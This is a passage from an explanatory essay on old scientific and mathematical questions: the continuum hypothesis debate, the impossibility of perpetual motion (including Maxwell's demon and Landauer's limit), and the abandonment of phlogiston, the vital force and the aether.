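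About ten years later Woodin began to argue that the hypothesis is true. He now hopes to build "Ultimate L", a universe as orderly as Gödel's L that, unlike L, can contain all the large cardinals. The axiom that every set belongs to Ultimate L would settle essentially every question that forcing has shown to be unsolvable in ZFC, and it implies that there are ℵ₁ reals. He also found that two stronger versions of his old axiom, both covering arbitrary sets of reals, are equivalent and conflict with Martin's Maximum in various models. He concluded that the forcing approach is "doomed". Other set theorists told Quanta Magazine that this argument is conjectural.

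The main objection to Ultimate L is that nobody has shown that it exists. Woodin himself warned in *Towards an ultimate version of L* that the evidence for it might be "simply a prelude to a refutation". In 2021 he was 400 pages into an attempted proof. In 2025 Asperó and Schindler still considered it unclear how far the programme could go. Quanta Magazine's *Is Mathematics Mostly Chaos or Mostly Order?* (2025) reports that two newly defined kinds of infinity challenge the long-standing plan to define the mathematical universe.

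Woodin replies that the matter now depends on precise conjectures that mathematicians can prove or refute. That is better than arguing about taste, but even after a proof, people would still have to decide whether to adopt the axiom. Woodin has found a strong structural case on each side, and he accepts that another discovery could change his mind again.

### Whether the question is definite

Solomon Feferman doubted that the continuum hypothesis has an answer to discover. In *Is CH a definite mathematical problem?* (1997), he traced his "gut feeling" that the problem is inherently vague partly to the history of failed attempts and the theorem of Levy and Solovay, but mainly to philosophy. The hypothesis concerns arbitrary sets of real numbers, and he thought that nobody could make "arbitrary" precise without changing what the hypothesis is about. For example, Gödel's L makes it precise by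 admitting only definable sets, but those are no longer arbitrary.

Feferman later tested the idea formally, using a set theory that applies ordinary logic to statements about numbers but does not assume that every statement about all sets is either true or false. He counted a statement as definite if this theory proves that it either holds or does not hold. He conjectured that the continuum hypothesis fails this test, and Michael Rathjen proved him right in *Indefiniteness in Semi-Intuitionistic Set Theories* (2016). The theorem makes Feferman's position precise, but it cannot persuade his opponents, because they accept ordinary logic for all statements about sets.

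Asperó and Schindler raise the most serious objection, asking how much mathematics someone can accept while doubting that the continuum hypothesis has an answer. Someone who accepts that arithmetic is definite will want to accept the Paris–Harrington theorem, a statement about finite sets that is hard to justify without infinite ones. Some accepted theorems about sets of reals require ℵ₁ stages of the universe. Whether the continuum hypothesis is true is already determined at the stage where sets of reals appear, so anyone who believes in the later stages should think it has an answer.

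A defender of Feferman can answer that those theorems follow from the axioms about the stages alone, and that these axioms hold in both Gödel's universe and Cohen's models. Accepting them does not determine which subsets each stage contains, which is the point in dispute. Feferman's appeal to the axioms is weaker. Silver (2008), in *CH and mathematics*, quotes him saying that the hypothesis is independent of "all remotely plausible axioms" extending ZFC. Martin's Maximum implies that the hypothesis is false, so Feferman's claim is true only if that axiom is not even remotely plausible, and many set theorists would disagree.

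### Many universes

In *The set-theoretic multiverse*, Joel David Hamkins (2011) argues that there are many concepts of set, each with its own universe. Forcing leads from any universe to others where the continuum hypothesis is true and to others where it is false, so he compares the hypothesis to a light switch. In his view, set theorists' detailed knowledge of when the hypothesis holds and what else can hold with it already answers the question, though not with a "yes" or "no".

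Hamkins also argues that no new axiom will settle the question in the way many people hope. In what he calls the dream solution, someone states an obviously true principle and proves that it decides the hypothesis. He says that the principle would no longer look obviously true after such a proof, because set theorists have long experience with both universes where the hypothesis holds and universes where it fails, and the principle would rule out one kind.

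Hamkins's opponents, who believe in a single universe of sets, can reply that this experience proves little. Cohen's construction works on countable models, which exist inside one universe, and no sequence can be generic over the universe of all sets. Opponents can therefore accept every theorem about forcing and still regard the other universes as useful fictions. Pluralists like Hamkins can point to geometry. Mathematicians build non-Euclidean models inside Euclidean space, but they no longer consider Euclid's geometry the only real one.

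Another objection is that even if there are many universes, some may be better than others. *The Landscape of Large Cardinals* (2022) notes that Hamkins concedes this, and suggests reading Woodin's programme as describing a particularly elegant universe. Hamkins answers that its appeal cannot make decades of work in other universes a mistake. The two sides therefore have little to disagree about in practice, since mathematicians could adopt Ultimate L as a standard without calling it the only truth.

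Some of the newest work drops the axiom of choice. Under the axiom of determinacy, which contradicts choice, one player has a winning strategy in every infinite game where two players take turns naming whole numbers. As *Gödel's Program in Set Theory* (2024) explains, determinacy supports the version of Cantor's hypothesis in which no set of reals has an intermediate size. It does not imply the version in which the number of reals is ℵ₁, because the two are equivalent only if choice is assumed.

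In October 2026 William Chan published a rule for comparing infinite sizes in such a setting, which Frontier's *The ABCD hypothesis* (2026) summarises. Under this rule, if a, b, c and d are infinite sizes with a ≤ b and c ≤ d, there are at most as many functions from a to b as from c to d exactly when a ≤ c and b ≤ d. The rule fails under the axiom of choice, which makes infinite sequences of countable ordinals as numerous as infinite sequences of whole numbers, even though ℵ₁, the number of countable ordinals, is larger than ℵ₀, the number of whole numbers. Determinacy gives the rule a coherent foundation for the real numbers.

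## Perpetual motion and the conservation of energy

The impossibility of perpetual motion rests on physical laws, because no set of axioms determines how real wheels, gases and magnets behave. These laws rule out machines that do useful work for ever without using anything up, but they allow motion that merely continues. A frictionless wheel would spin indefinitely, though it would slow down if it drove a mill.

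### Why an overbalanced wheel stops

Around 1150 the Indian mathematician Bhāskara II described a wheel with tilted or curved spokes partly filled with mercury. The mercury was supposed to shift as the wheel turned, so that one side would always be heavier.

A version with six balls is easy to calculate. Each ball weighs 1 kg and rolls in its own straight channel, 40 cm long, on the face of the wheel. The channel's inner end is 30 cm from the axle and its outer end is 50 cm from it, because the channel runs at right angles to the line from the inner end to the axle. The wheel is meant to turn clockwise. When a channel reaches the top it is level, with its outer end on the right. A moment later the outer end dips and the ball rolls out to it. Half a turn later the channel is level again, below the axle, and the ball rolls back in. The balls therefore go down the right side 50 cm from the axle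 and climb most of the left side 30 cm from it.

A ball's torque, or turning effect, is its weight times its horizontal distance from the axle. Suppose the six channels have turned 30, 90, 150, 210, 270 and 330 degrees past the top. Two balls are to the right of the axle, at horizontal distances of 49.6 and 30 cm, which total 79.6 cm. The other four are to the left, at 19.6, 15, 30 and 15 cm, which also total 79.6 cm. The wheel balances, and it swings back after a small push in either direction. A harder push only takes it to the next balanced position, a sixth of a turn further on. Over that sixth of a turn, the forward and backward torques cancel exactly.

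Changing the channels would not help. In this wheel, each ball falls 60 cm on its outer path and rises 60 cm on its inner path. The work gravity does on a weight depends only on its change in height, so gravity does no net work on a weight that returns to its starting point. This argument rules out every wheel driven by weights alone, but it relies on a law of gravity and does not cover machines that use heat or magnets.

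### Impossibility as a premise

Long before anyone had a general law of energy, people used the impossibility of perpetual motion to derive other results. In *Inclined plane* (1586), Stevin asked how much a slope's steepness affects the pull of an object resting on it. He imagined a loop of fourteen equal spheres hung around a triangular block with one sloping side twice as long as the other. Four spheres lie on the long side, two on the short side, and eight hang below.

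If the four outweighed the two, the loop would slide round. Each sphere would move into another's place, leaving the arrangement unchanged, so the sliding would never stop. Stevin called this "perpetual motion, which is absurd". The same would happen if the two outweighed the four, so the two groups must balance. The eight hanging spheres pull equally on both sides and can be removed. Stevin correctly concluded that a sphere on the long side pulls half as hard as one on the short side.

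Stevin did not explain why perpetual motion is absurd. The historian of science William Whewell thought Stevin would probably have answered that if a chain moves under its own weight, the weight must tend to bring it to some particular position. That answer expresses a conviction about mechanics rather than the result of experiments. But anyone with a ramp and a balance can test Stevin's conclusion, and a successful test gives some support to his premise.

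In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot used the impossibility of perpetual motion to find how much work an engine can get from heat. He pictured heat as an indestructible fluid that does work by passing from a hot body to a cold one, much as falling water drives a mill. An ideal engine is reversible, meaning that running it backwards with the same amount of work returns the same heat to the hot body. If another engine got more work from the same heat, part of that work could drive the reversible engine backwards and return all the heat, and the rest would be work produced without using up any heat. Carnot concluded that no engine can get more work from the same heat than a reversible one, and that the maximum work from a given amount of heat depends only on the temperatures of the two bodies.

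An engine converts some heat into work, so heat is not an indestructible fluid. Yoshida notes in a conference paper that physicists later rejected Carnot's conservation of heat, but that a temperature difference is still necessary for extracting work from heat. Carnot's limit on engine efficiency still holds, though it needed a new argument because the original one assumed that heat is conserved.

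### Measuring the exchange rate

In 1842 the German physician Julius Robert Mayer argued that heat and work convert into each other at a fixed rate. He estimated that warming a quantity of water by 1 °C takes as much work as raising it about 365 metres. James Prescott Joule, a Manchester brewer's son, measured the rate in several different ways. Joule, in *On the Mechanical Equivalent of Heat* (1850), expressed it as the number of foot-pounds of work that warm one pound of water by 1 °F:

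| Method | Foot-pounds |
|---|---|
| Boring cannon (Joule's calculation from Count Rumford's data) | 1,034 |
| Electromagnetic machine, 1843 | 838 |
| Water forced through narrow tubes, 1843 | 770 |
| Paddle-wheel in water, sperm oil and mercury, 1845–47 | 781.5, 782.1, 787.6 |
| Improved paddle-wheel, 1850 | 772 |

In the 1850 experiments on water, two lead weights of 29 pounds each turned a brass paddle-wheel inside a copper vessel as they fell. In each run, Joule wound the weights up and let them fall about 63 inches twenty times, which warmed the water by a little more than half a degree Fahrenheit. He paired each run with a trial in which the wheel stood still, to measure how much heat the vessel exchanged with the room.

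The early results varied more than this list shows. In an 1845 report on the paddle-wheel, Joule gave a figure of 890, which he left out of his 1850 summary. Later work supported his final value. According to the 1897 lecture *On the mechanical equivalent of heat*, his determinations of 1849 and 1878 were 772.69 and 772.55. The modern figure is about 778, within 1 per cent of both.

In *On the Conservation of Force* (1847), Helmholtz derived a general principle of energy conservation from the assumption that no combination of natural bodies can produce force continually from nothing. By "force" he meant what physicists now call energy. Suppose a system can move from one arrangement to another by two routes, and one yields more work than the other. One could let the system take the route that yields more, use part of the work to bring it back by the other, and repeat the cycle for an unlimited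 surplus. The assumption rules this out, so the work must depend only on the starting and final arrangements.

From this he derived a quantity that stays constant, the sum of two parts. The first, ½mv² for a mass m moving at speed v, is the energy of motion. The second, which he called the sum of the tensions, is the energy stored in the positions of bodies that attract or repel each other. He then extended the principle to heat, electricity and magnetism.

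Helmholtz derived the conservation of energy from the impossibility of perpetual motion, so citing his derivation as evidence for that impossibility would be circular. Independent evidence comes from measurements like Joule's, which could have given a different ratio of work to heat for each process.

### Machines of the first and second kind

The conservation of energy is the first law of thermodynamics. It rules out a perpetual motion machine of the first kind, which would create energy. A machine of the second kind would create no energy, but would take heat from surroundings at a single temperature and turn all of it into work. A ship could then run on the warmth of the sea. The sea holds plenty of energy, because cooling a kilogram of water by 1 °C releases enough to lift it 427 metres.

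The second law of thermodynamics rules out perpetual motion machines of the second kind. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves, 2025) gives two equivalent versions of the law. Rudolf Clausius's version is that no process can transfer heat from a colder body to a hotter one with no other final result. Lord Kelvin's is that no process can convert heat from a source at a single temperature into work with no other final result.

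The new law repaired Carnot's argument. Between 100 °C and 20 °C (373 and 293 degrees above absolute zero), a reversible engine turns 1 − 293/373 of the heat into work, or about 21 per cent. From 100 joules of heat it makes 21 joules of work and passes 79 to the cold body. Suppose a rival engine made 30 joules of work from the same heat and passed on 70. Using 21 of the 30 to run the reversible engine backwards would take 79 joules from the cold body and return 100 to the hot one. The hot body would have lost nothing overall, the cold body would have lost 9 joules, and 9 joules of work would be left over. The first law allows this because energy is conserved, but Kelvin's version of the second law forbids it.

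Physicists also state the second law in terms of entropy. When heat Q enters a large body at absolute temperature T, the body's entropy rises by Q/T, and when the same heat leaves, the entropy falls by Q/T. The total entropy of an isolated system never decreases. In the example, the cold body's entropy falls by 9/293 joules per degree and no other entropy rises to offset this, so the total decreases.

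### Noether's theorem and the expanding universe

In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether connected the first law with a symmetry by proving that, for a very wide class of physical theories, energy is conserved if the laws do not change with time. For example, an object moving along a line has energy E = ½mv² + V, where V is its stored energy at each position. ½mv² changes at the rate v × ma, where a is the object's acceleration, and V changes at the rate v × (slope of V). The force ma is minus the slope, so these two changes cancel, and E can change only if V at a fixed position changes with time.

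If gravity grew stronger every afternoon, for instance, a machine could gain energy by lifting weights in the morning and letting them fall later. Noether's theorem reduces the question of whether energy is conserved to whether the laws of physics stay the same over time, which physicists can check in many other ways.

The expanding universe does change with time. In *The Expanding Universe*, Davis (2025) calculates how the energy in a region changes as the region expands with the universe. When all distances double, the energy of matter at rest stays the same. The energy of radiation halves because its wavelength doubles. If empty space has a constant energy density, as the standard model of cosmology assumes, the vacuum energy increases eightfold. These changes do not add up to zero, and Davis concludes that no total energy one can define for the universe is conserved.

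This does not make a usable machine possible, because energy is still conserved at every point and in every interaction. An engine can only put out energy that it already holds or receives from its surroundings. Radiation from distant galaxies arrives weakened, but Davis explains that it loses no energy on the way. Observers measure less energy because they are moving away from the source.

A machine that spans cosmic distances is harder to rule out. *Cosmic cable* (2019) describes Edward Harrison's proposal to tie ropes to distant receding bodies and draw work from the expansion of the universe. Harrison thought this energy would come from nothing, while Paul Davies concluded that in a similar scheme it would not. In 2004 *Energy Emission by Quantum Systems in an Expanding FRW Metric* found no consensus on what the schemes mean. Even so, the ropes could not power anything for ever if Krauss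 and Starkman are right. They argue in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (1999) that any civilisation can recover only a finite amount of energy, whatever the history of the expansion, unless exotic effects of strong gravity help.

### Maxwell's demon

In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell wrote of "picking a hole" in the second law. He imagined a tiny being that controls a frictionless door between two chambers of gas at the same temperature. By letting fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, it would heat one chamber and cool the other without doing any work. An engine could then run on the temperature difference.

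Marian Smoluchowski showed that an automatic door would not work, because a door light enough for molecules to operate would itself shake with heat and let them through in both directions. His argument left open whether a being or a computer could succeed by using information about the molecules.

In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the problem to a box containing one molecule, kept at temperature T by its surroundings. The demon finds out which half the molecule is in and inserts a partition that can slide like a piston. The molecule pushes the partition to the far end, lifting a weight, and draws in heat to replace the energy it gives up. The pressure of one molecule in a volume V is kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree. The work done as the volume doubles is kT ln 2, or about 0.693kT, which is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 degrees above absolute zero, roughly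 room temperature. The box is then as it was before, and heat from surroundings at a single temperature has become work.

Szilard argued that acquiring the information must produce enough entropy to preserve the second law, but it remained unclear whether the entropy came from measuring, recording or erasing. Rolf Landauer found the missing part of the explanation in 1961 by studying what it takes to reset a memory. A bit may hold 0 or 1, and erasing it means using the same procedure to set it to 0 whichever value it held. The laws of motion, applied to the memory and its surroundings together, never turn two different states into one, so the difference between the starting states must pass into the surroundings. If 0 and 1 were equally likely, erasure lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, and the surroundings, at temperature T, must receive at least kT ln 2 of heat.

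Charles Bennett then showed that a computer can carry out any calculation reversibly by recording every step, copying the answer, and running backwards to clear the record. A measurement can be reversible too, so in principle neither computation nor measurement has to dissipate energy. But after each cycle the demon's memory still holds one bit about where the molecule was. Erasing that bit takes at least kT ln 2 of work, which is all the work the cycle produced. Oliver Penrose had made the same point about erasure in 1970.

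A demon with a large blank memory could put off erasing it, but it would eventually fill up. Filling one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, would give about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ joules at room temperature, enough to lift a one-milligram grain of sand about 2 millimetres.

This reply looks circular if Landauer's limit is derived from the second law. de Oliveira Junior and colleagues present a proof of the limit, due to David Reeb and Michael Wolf, that doesn't assume the law directly. The proof assumes that the surroundings start at a definite temperature, that the memory starts out uncorrelated with them, and that the two evolve together reversibly, with nothing else involved. In reported violations of the limit, the memory turns out to have been correlated with its surroundings at the start. The proof is a good answer to the charge of circularity, but it depends on these physical assumptions, and false assumptions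 have undone other theorems about the physical world.

According to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), Landauer's limit on the heat released by erasing a bit went untested for about five decades. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues used laser light to hold a glass bead about 2 micrometres wide in either of two positions, which stood for 0 and 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the positions, tilted the trap to push the bead to one side, and raised the barrier again. They calculated the heat from the bead's path and averaged it over more than 600 cycles. The heat fell towards the limit as they slowed the process. Later experiments reached the limit with nanomagnets, trapped ions and superconducting devices.

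Two effects can make a result look like a violation. If the procedure works only 90 per cent of the time, some uncertainty remains in the memory and the minimum energy needed falls to 0.37 kT. The energy needed can also be below kT ln 2 if the two positions give the bead different amounts of room, because moving into the roomier one offsets part of it.

### How certain a physical law is

Joule's measurements alone could not have ruled out a machine that gains 1 per cent in energy per cycle. Measurements, unlike the proof that a ruler and compass cannot double the cube, always leave room for a violation too small for the instruments to detect. A new observation could also overturn the law of conservation of energy, a possibility physicists have twice taken seriously.

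In 1924 Niels Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater suggested that when light interacts with atoms, energy is conserved only on average. If so, when an X-ray bounces off an electron, the scattered X-ray and the recoiling electron need not appear at the same moment. In 1925 Walther Bothe and Hans Geiger found that the two appeared together far more often than chance would explain. *Contemporary Cosmology from Lakatos' viewpoint* (2023) cites this experiment as a refutation of such proposals.

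Bohr raised the idea again a few years later, because electrons from radioactive decay carried away less energy than the atoms lost. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an unseen particle carried the rest. His proposal preserved the law but wasn't evidence for it, since anyone can explain missing energy by assuming something invisible. The evidence came in 1956, when Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected the particle, now called the neutrino.

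The second law is certain in a weaker sense, because it is statistical. The chance that 100 gas molecules are all in the left half of a box is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A thimbleful of air contains more than 10¹⁹ molecules, so nobody will ever see them all gather in one half, but such fluctuations are common with only a few molecules. Maxwell's demon was a serious challenge to the law because it would have accumulated these fluctuations.

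These doubts hardly matter to someone judging an invention. The Academy of Sciences rejected perpetual motion in 1775, before either law had been formulated, and an examiner today has both, backed by measurements on every kind of machine yet built. The laws are also harder to get around than a proof about ruler and compass. A geometer can get around that proof by putting two marks on the ruler, but an inventor gains nothing by changing the parts of a perpetual motion machine, because the laws apply to the new parts too.

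## Phlogiston, vital force and the aether

The laws of thermodynamics make a perpetual motion machine impossible. Other old questions no longer needed an answer once scientists rejected a premise behind them. These include what phlogiston weighs, how the vital force acts on matter and how fast the Earth moves through the aether.

### What burning bodies were thought to lose

In the early eighteenth century the German physician Georg Ernst Stahl taught that every combustible body contains phlogiston and gives it off as it burns. A metal heated in air loses its shine and turns into a powder, which chemists called a calx. Stahl thought that metals also contained phlogiston and that the calx was what remained when they lost it. As Mapping Ignorance's *Is water H₂O?* explains, heating the calx with charcoal brought the metal back, supposedly because the charcoal restored the phlogiston.

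Chemists used phlogiston theory to explain many things. The English chemist Joseph Priestley wrote in 1776 that burning and breathing load the air with phlogiston until nothing more can burn in it, which would explain why a candle goes out in a closed jar. *Philip Ball argues that phlogiston was actually a pretty good idea* adds acidity, respiration and plant growth to the list. In the early 1780s Priestley heated lead calx in "inflammable air", now called hydrogen, which several chemists believed was phlogiston itself. The gas disappeared and the calx turned into lead, as the theory predicted.

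If phlogiston was a substance, it made sense to ask what it weighed. Wood gets lighter when it burns, but metals get heavier when they turn into calx, as Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau established for a series of metals in 1772. Some chemists suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. Others thought that something heavier enters the metal as the phlogiston leaves, which was at least compatible with the measurements.

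### Lavoisier's closed vessels

Antoine Lavoisier suspected that the extra weight came from the air. In 1774 he sealed tin in a glass vessel with air and heated it until part of the tin had turned into calx. The sealed vessel weighed the same as before. When he opened it, air rushed in, and the vessel gained almost exactly as much weight as the tin had. The tin had therefore taken its extra weight from the air inside.

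Mercury was especially useful because its calx turns back into metal without charcoal, which was supposed to supply the phlogiston. In his *Memoir on the Nature of the Principle Which Combines with Metals*, Lavoisier describes heating one ounce of the calx, or 576 grains, by itself. After two and a half hours, all of it had become liquid mercury weighing 522 grains, 54 less than the calx, and a gas had collected in a bell jar.

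In *Elements of Chemistry* (1789), Lavoisier describes a longer experiment in which he formed mercury calx and then decomposed it. He heated four ounces of mercury for twelve days in contact with 50 cubic inches of air. Red calx formed on the mercury, the air shrank by 7 or 8 cubic inches, and a candle would not burn in what remained. He then heated the 45 grains of calx more strongly and got 41½ grains of mercury and 7 or 8 cubic inches of a gas in which a candle burned brilliantly. Mixing this gas with the leftover air gave something like ordinary air. The gas, which he named oxygen, accounted for 3½ of the 45 grains, or 7.8 per cent. The modern figure for oxygen's share of mercury oxide by weight is 7.4 per cent.

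Phlogiston's defenders still had one good piece of evidence. Many metals give off inflammable air when they dissolve in acid, whereas their calxes dissolve without giving off any, as expected if the gas were phlogiston from the metal. Lavoisier could not explain this until 1783, when he learned that burning inflammable air produces water. He concluded that water is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, and that the dissolving metal takes the oxygen and releases the hydrogen. According to *Kuhn and the Chemical Revolution*, he had avoided a confrontation over phlogiston for years and attacked it openly only after this discovery. In 1785 he called Stahl's phlogiston "imaginary", and by 1789 most chemists agreed with him.

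### Whether chemists dropped phlogiston too soon

The philosopher Hasok Chang thinks they did. In his view, the evidence available in the 1780s did not settle the dispute. According to a review in Chemistry World, he concludes that phlogiston in effect came back later under different names. *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* (Kusch, 2015) describes the wider claim that science progresses better when several "systems of practice" deal with the same part of nature, even if they share no common standard.

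Stahl's followers could explain why metals resemble one another, since they believed all metals were rich in phlogiston. Lavoisier treated the metals as separate elements and had no explanation for their shared shine. Physicists now attribute the shine to electrons that move freely through the metal, and chemists define oxidation as a loss of electrons. Lavoisier also attributed the heat of a fire to caloric, the indestructible heat fluid that Carnot later used and physicists then abandoned.

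Chang's critics disagree about how to interpret the rejection of phlogiston. Jacoby, in *The Chemical Revolution and Perspectivism*, classes Kusch's reply as sociological and wants a more realist one, which would give more weight to what the theories got right about the world. Klein (2014) points out that Lavoisier's theory dealt with a narrow range of substances, while chemists of the time also analysed fats, oils, gums, resins and many other materials. If much of that work continued regardless of who was right about phlogiston, chemists lost less by dropping it than Chang suggests.

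Equating phlogiston with electrons does not make the original question answerable either. When mercury turns into calx, its electrons shift towards the oxygen but stay in the calx. Energy does leave, but it is not an ingredient of the metal. Chemists who kept phlogiston might have reached some later ideas sooner, but they would never have found the weight of the substance that metals were supposed to lose on heating, because there is no such substance.

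### Urea and the vital force

Many early nineteenth-century chemists believed that living bodies use a vital force to make their substances. The Swedish chemist Jöns Jacob Berzelius described it in 1837 as lying "entirely outside of the inorganic elements", unlike gravity or electrical polarity. The question was what this force is and how it acts on ordinary matter.

According to a popular story, Friedrich Wöhler disproved the vital force in 1828 by making urea, a substance found in urine, from inorganic chemicals. McGill Office for Science and Society's *A Vital Force* still tells it this way. Ramberg (2000), in *The Death of Vitalism and the Birth of Organic Chemistry*, shows that the story developed later. Wöhler had been trying to make ammonium cyanate, which in theory should be a salt. He got white crystals that did not behave like a salt and identified them as urea. The result impressed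 most chemists at the time because urea and ammonium cyanate contain the same atoms (one carbon, one oxygen, two nitrogen and four hydrogen) in different arrangements.

Berzelius congratulated Wöhler warmly, but nine years later he wrote a 26-page introduction to organic chemistry that defended the vital force and did not mention urea. The physiologist Johannes Müller doubted that urea was a true organic compound. Wöhler had obtained his cyanic acid and ammonia from organic materials, and he saw that a believer in the vital force could therefore say they still had something organic in them.

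Ramberg finds the first published version of the legend in Hermann Kopp's history of chemistry from the 1840s. Hermann Kolbe, who had studied under Wöhler, expanded it in a textbook of 1854. Ramberg also examined 33 American textbooks from 1922 to 1996 and found that 30 mention the synthesis. Historians deny that the synthesis was decisive, mainly because vitalism was a loose family of beliefs. A vitalist could accept that chemists can make organic compounds and still deny that chemistry explains a living organism. Even so, Wöhler's synthesis and later ones, such as Kolbe's synthesis of acetic acid, gradually discredited the claim that only living things can make such compounds. Vitalists increasingly based their arguments on what organisms do and how they take shape.

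### Sea urchin embryos and yeast juice

The development of embryos provided the best evidence for vitalism. In 1888 Wilhelm Roux killed one cell of a two-celled frog embryo with a hot needle, and the other cell grew into half an embryo. This fit the idea that an embryo is a machine whose parts are divided among its cells. But in 1891 Hans Driesch shook two-celled sea urchin embryos until the cells separated, and single cells grew into small but complete larvae. Driesch argued that nobody can cut a machine in half and get two whole machines. He concluded that something non-material, which he called entelechy, directs development.

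Driesch's observations have held up, but his premise about machines was false. Each cell of an early embryo carries a full copy of the genetic instructions in its DNA, and signals from neighbouring cells influence which instructions it uses. In Roux's experiment the dead cell had stayed attached, but when J. F. McClendon removed one of the two frog cells completely in 1910, the other formed a whole embryo. Nobody in the 1890s could have known about the role of DNA, so Driesch's inference was reasonable. But entelechy gave no way to predict when an embryo would fail to recover. The upper half of an eight-celled sea urchin embryo, for instance, does not form a complete larva by itself.

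Fermentation also seemed to require life. Louis Pasteur had argued that yeast must be alive to turn sugar into alcohol. In 1897 Eduard Buchner ground yeast with sand until the cells broke, squeezed out the juice in a hydraulic press and added sugar. The juice produced carbon dioxide and alcohol without any living cells. Some critics suspected that bits of living matter had survived in it, but the juice still worked after filtering and in the presence of chloroform, which stops living yeast. Biochemists later identified the enzymes in the juice, proteins that each speed up a particular reaction, and worked out each step from sugar to alcohol.

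Several results together made the vital force unnecessary to biologists. Max Rubner reported in 1894 that the heat a dog gives off matches the energy in its food to within about 1 per cent, so any separate force could have done little work in the body. Enzymes, genes and, from 1953, the structure of DNA each explained something that vitalists had attributed to the vital force. Most biologists eventually stopped discussing the idea without ever having refuted it in general.

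### Measuring the aether wind

The case for the aether started from the fact that two beams of light from the same source can cancel each other and leave darkness. Maxwell, in *Ether*, an encyclopaedia article from the 1870s, reasoned that two portions of a substance cannot annihilate each other, so light must be a process in a substance, much as sound is a process in air. He also argued that because light takes time to travel, something has to hold its energy on the way. From the strength of sunlight he estimated that this medium is about a billionth as rigid as steel. He said there could be "no doubt" that something material fills the space between the stars.

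If the aether fills space, the Earth must be moving through it, and the Earth's orbital speed of about 30 km per second should affect measurements of light. Maxwell thought the effect on a beam sent out and back, about one part in a hundred million, was too small to detect. Michelson and Morley, in *On the Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether* (1887), looked for it by splitting a beam of light, sending the halves along two paths at right angles, and bringing them back together. The recombined light formed bright and dark fringes, which would shift if one half fell behind the other.

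Let c be the speed of light, v the Earth's speed and D the length of each path. Relative to the apparatus, light travelling along the direction of motion goes one way at c − v and the other way at c + v. Its round trip through the aether is about 2D(1 + v²/c²) long. Light travelling across the direction of motion follows a slanting route of about 2D(1 + v²/2c²). The difference is Dv²/c², and turning the apparatus by 90 degrees reverses it, so the total change is 2Dv²/c². Repeated reflections made D about 11 metres, or 20 million wavelengths. Since v/c is about 1/10,000, the fringes should have shifted by 0.4 of the distance between them.

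The mirrors stood on a stone slab 1.5 metres square that floated on mercury and turned once every six minutes. Michelson and Morley found that any shift could not be much greater than 0.01 of a fringe, and was certainly less than a twentieth of the prediction and probably less than a fortieth. The shift depends on the square of the speed, so the Earth's speed through the aether was probably less than a sixth of its orbital speed.

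Michelson and Morley concluded that their result refuted Augustin-Jean Fresnel's theory, in which the aether stays still while the Earth moves through it. They did not infer that there was no aether. George Stokes had proposed that the Earth carries the nearby aether along with it, which would explain their result, but Hendrik Lorentz had shown that Stokes's assumptions contradict one another.

### Lorentz and Einstein

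Lorentz saved the stationary aether in 1892 by suggesting that bodies contract along their direction of motion by a fraction v²/2c². This contraction makes the two light paths equal and shortens the Earth's diameter by about 6 centimetres. George FitzGerald had published the same idea in 1889. Lorentz gave a physical reason for it in *The Relative Motion of the Earth and the Aether*. Molecular forces determine the size of a solid body, and if they act through the aether, as he assumed electric forces do, motion through it could well change them. By 1904 he had developed the theory so far that almost no experiment could be expected to reveal the Earth's motion through the aether.

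Einstein (1905), in *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*, postulated that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion and that light in empty space has the same speed c however its source moves. These postulates seem to conflict, since someone chasing a beam of light ought to find it slower. Einstein removed the conflict by asking how anyone can tell that two distant events are simultaneous. His rule was to set two clocks so that light takes the same time to travel each way between them. Observers in relative motion who follow this rule disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. They also disagree about the length of a moving rod, because measuring it requires noting where both ends are at the same moment. Lorentz's contraction follows from the postulates without any assumption about molecular forces. The theory needs no state of absolute rest, and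 Einstein called the aether "superfluous".

Einstein's theory and the final form of Lorentz's predict the same results, so no experiment decided between them. But Lorentz had to assume that motion affects every force in matter the way it affects electric forces. In Einstein's theory this follows from how space and time work, so it should also apply to forces that nobody knew about in 1905. Muons are unstable particles that decay through one of those forces, and they do last longer when they move fast, by the factor the theory predicts.

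Physicists have kept repeating Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment with greater precision. Nagel, Parker and colleagues (2014), in *Direct Terrestrial Test of Lorentz Symmetry in Electrodynamics to 10⁻¹⁸*, compared microwaves circulating in two sapphire cylinders set at right angles, cooled to near absolute zero and rotated every 100 seconds for a year. The relative change in frequency with direction was (9.2 ± 10.7) × 10⁻¹⁹, which is consistent with zero. Michelson and Morley had expected an effect billions of times larger. *Data Tables for Lorentz and CPT Violation* (Kostelecký and Russell, 2008, updated January 2026) lists searches for many kinds of departure from Einstein's symmetry, with no confirmed case. The searches continue because some proposed theories of quantum gravity allow small departures. A confirmed departure could make the question of a preferred state of rest meaningful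 again.

### Dissolving a question or changing the subject

Researchers can also drop a question without learning anything about it. From 1913, behaviourists in America held that psychology should study only behaviour, and for decades few of them investigated mental images. They had no theory that explained what people report about such images, and researchers later returned to the subject. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings and asked whether both showed the same object. The time people needed rose steadily with the angle between the two views, as if they were turning the object in their minds.

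A question has dissolved if the new theory explains both the old observations, including those that had supported the false premise, and why the question had seemed to make sense. The same demanding standard applies to proposals to replace the problem of AI alignment with a different one.

Special relativity explains one of the aether theory's successes without an aether. In 1851 Hippolyte Fizeau found that flowing water speeds up light travelling with the current, but only by a fraction of the water's speed. Fresnel had predicted this fraction by supposing that moving matter drags some aether along. It equals 1 − 1/n², where n is the refractive index, and is about 0.44 for water. Einstein's rule for combining two velocities u and v in the same direction is (u + v)/(1 + uv/c²). Max von Laue noted in 1907 that if u is c/n, the speed of light in still water, and v is the speed of the water,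 the rule gives very nearly c/n + v(1 − 1/n²), which contains Fresnel's fraction. At everyday speeds uv/c² is so small that velocities appear simply to add, which is why people expected the Earth's motion to change the measured speed of light.

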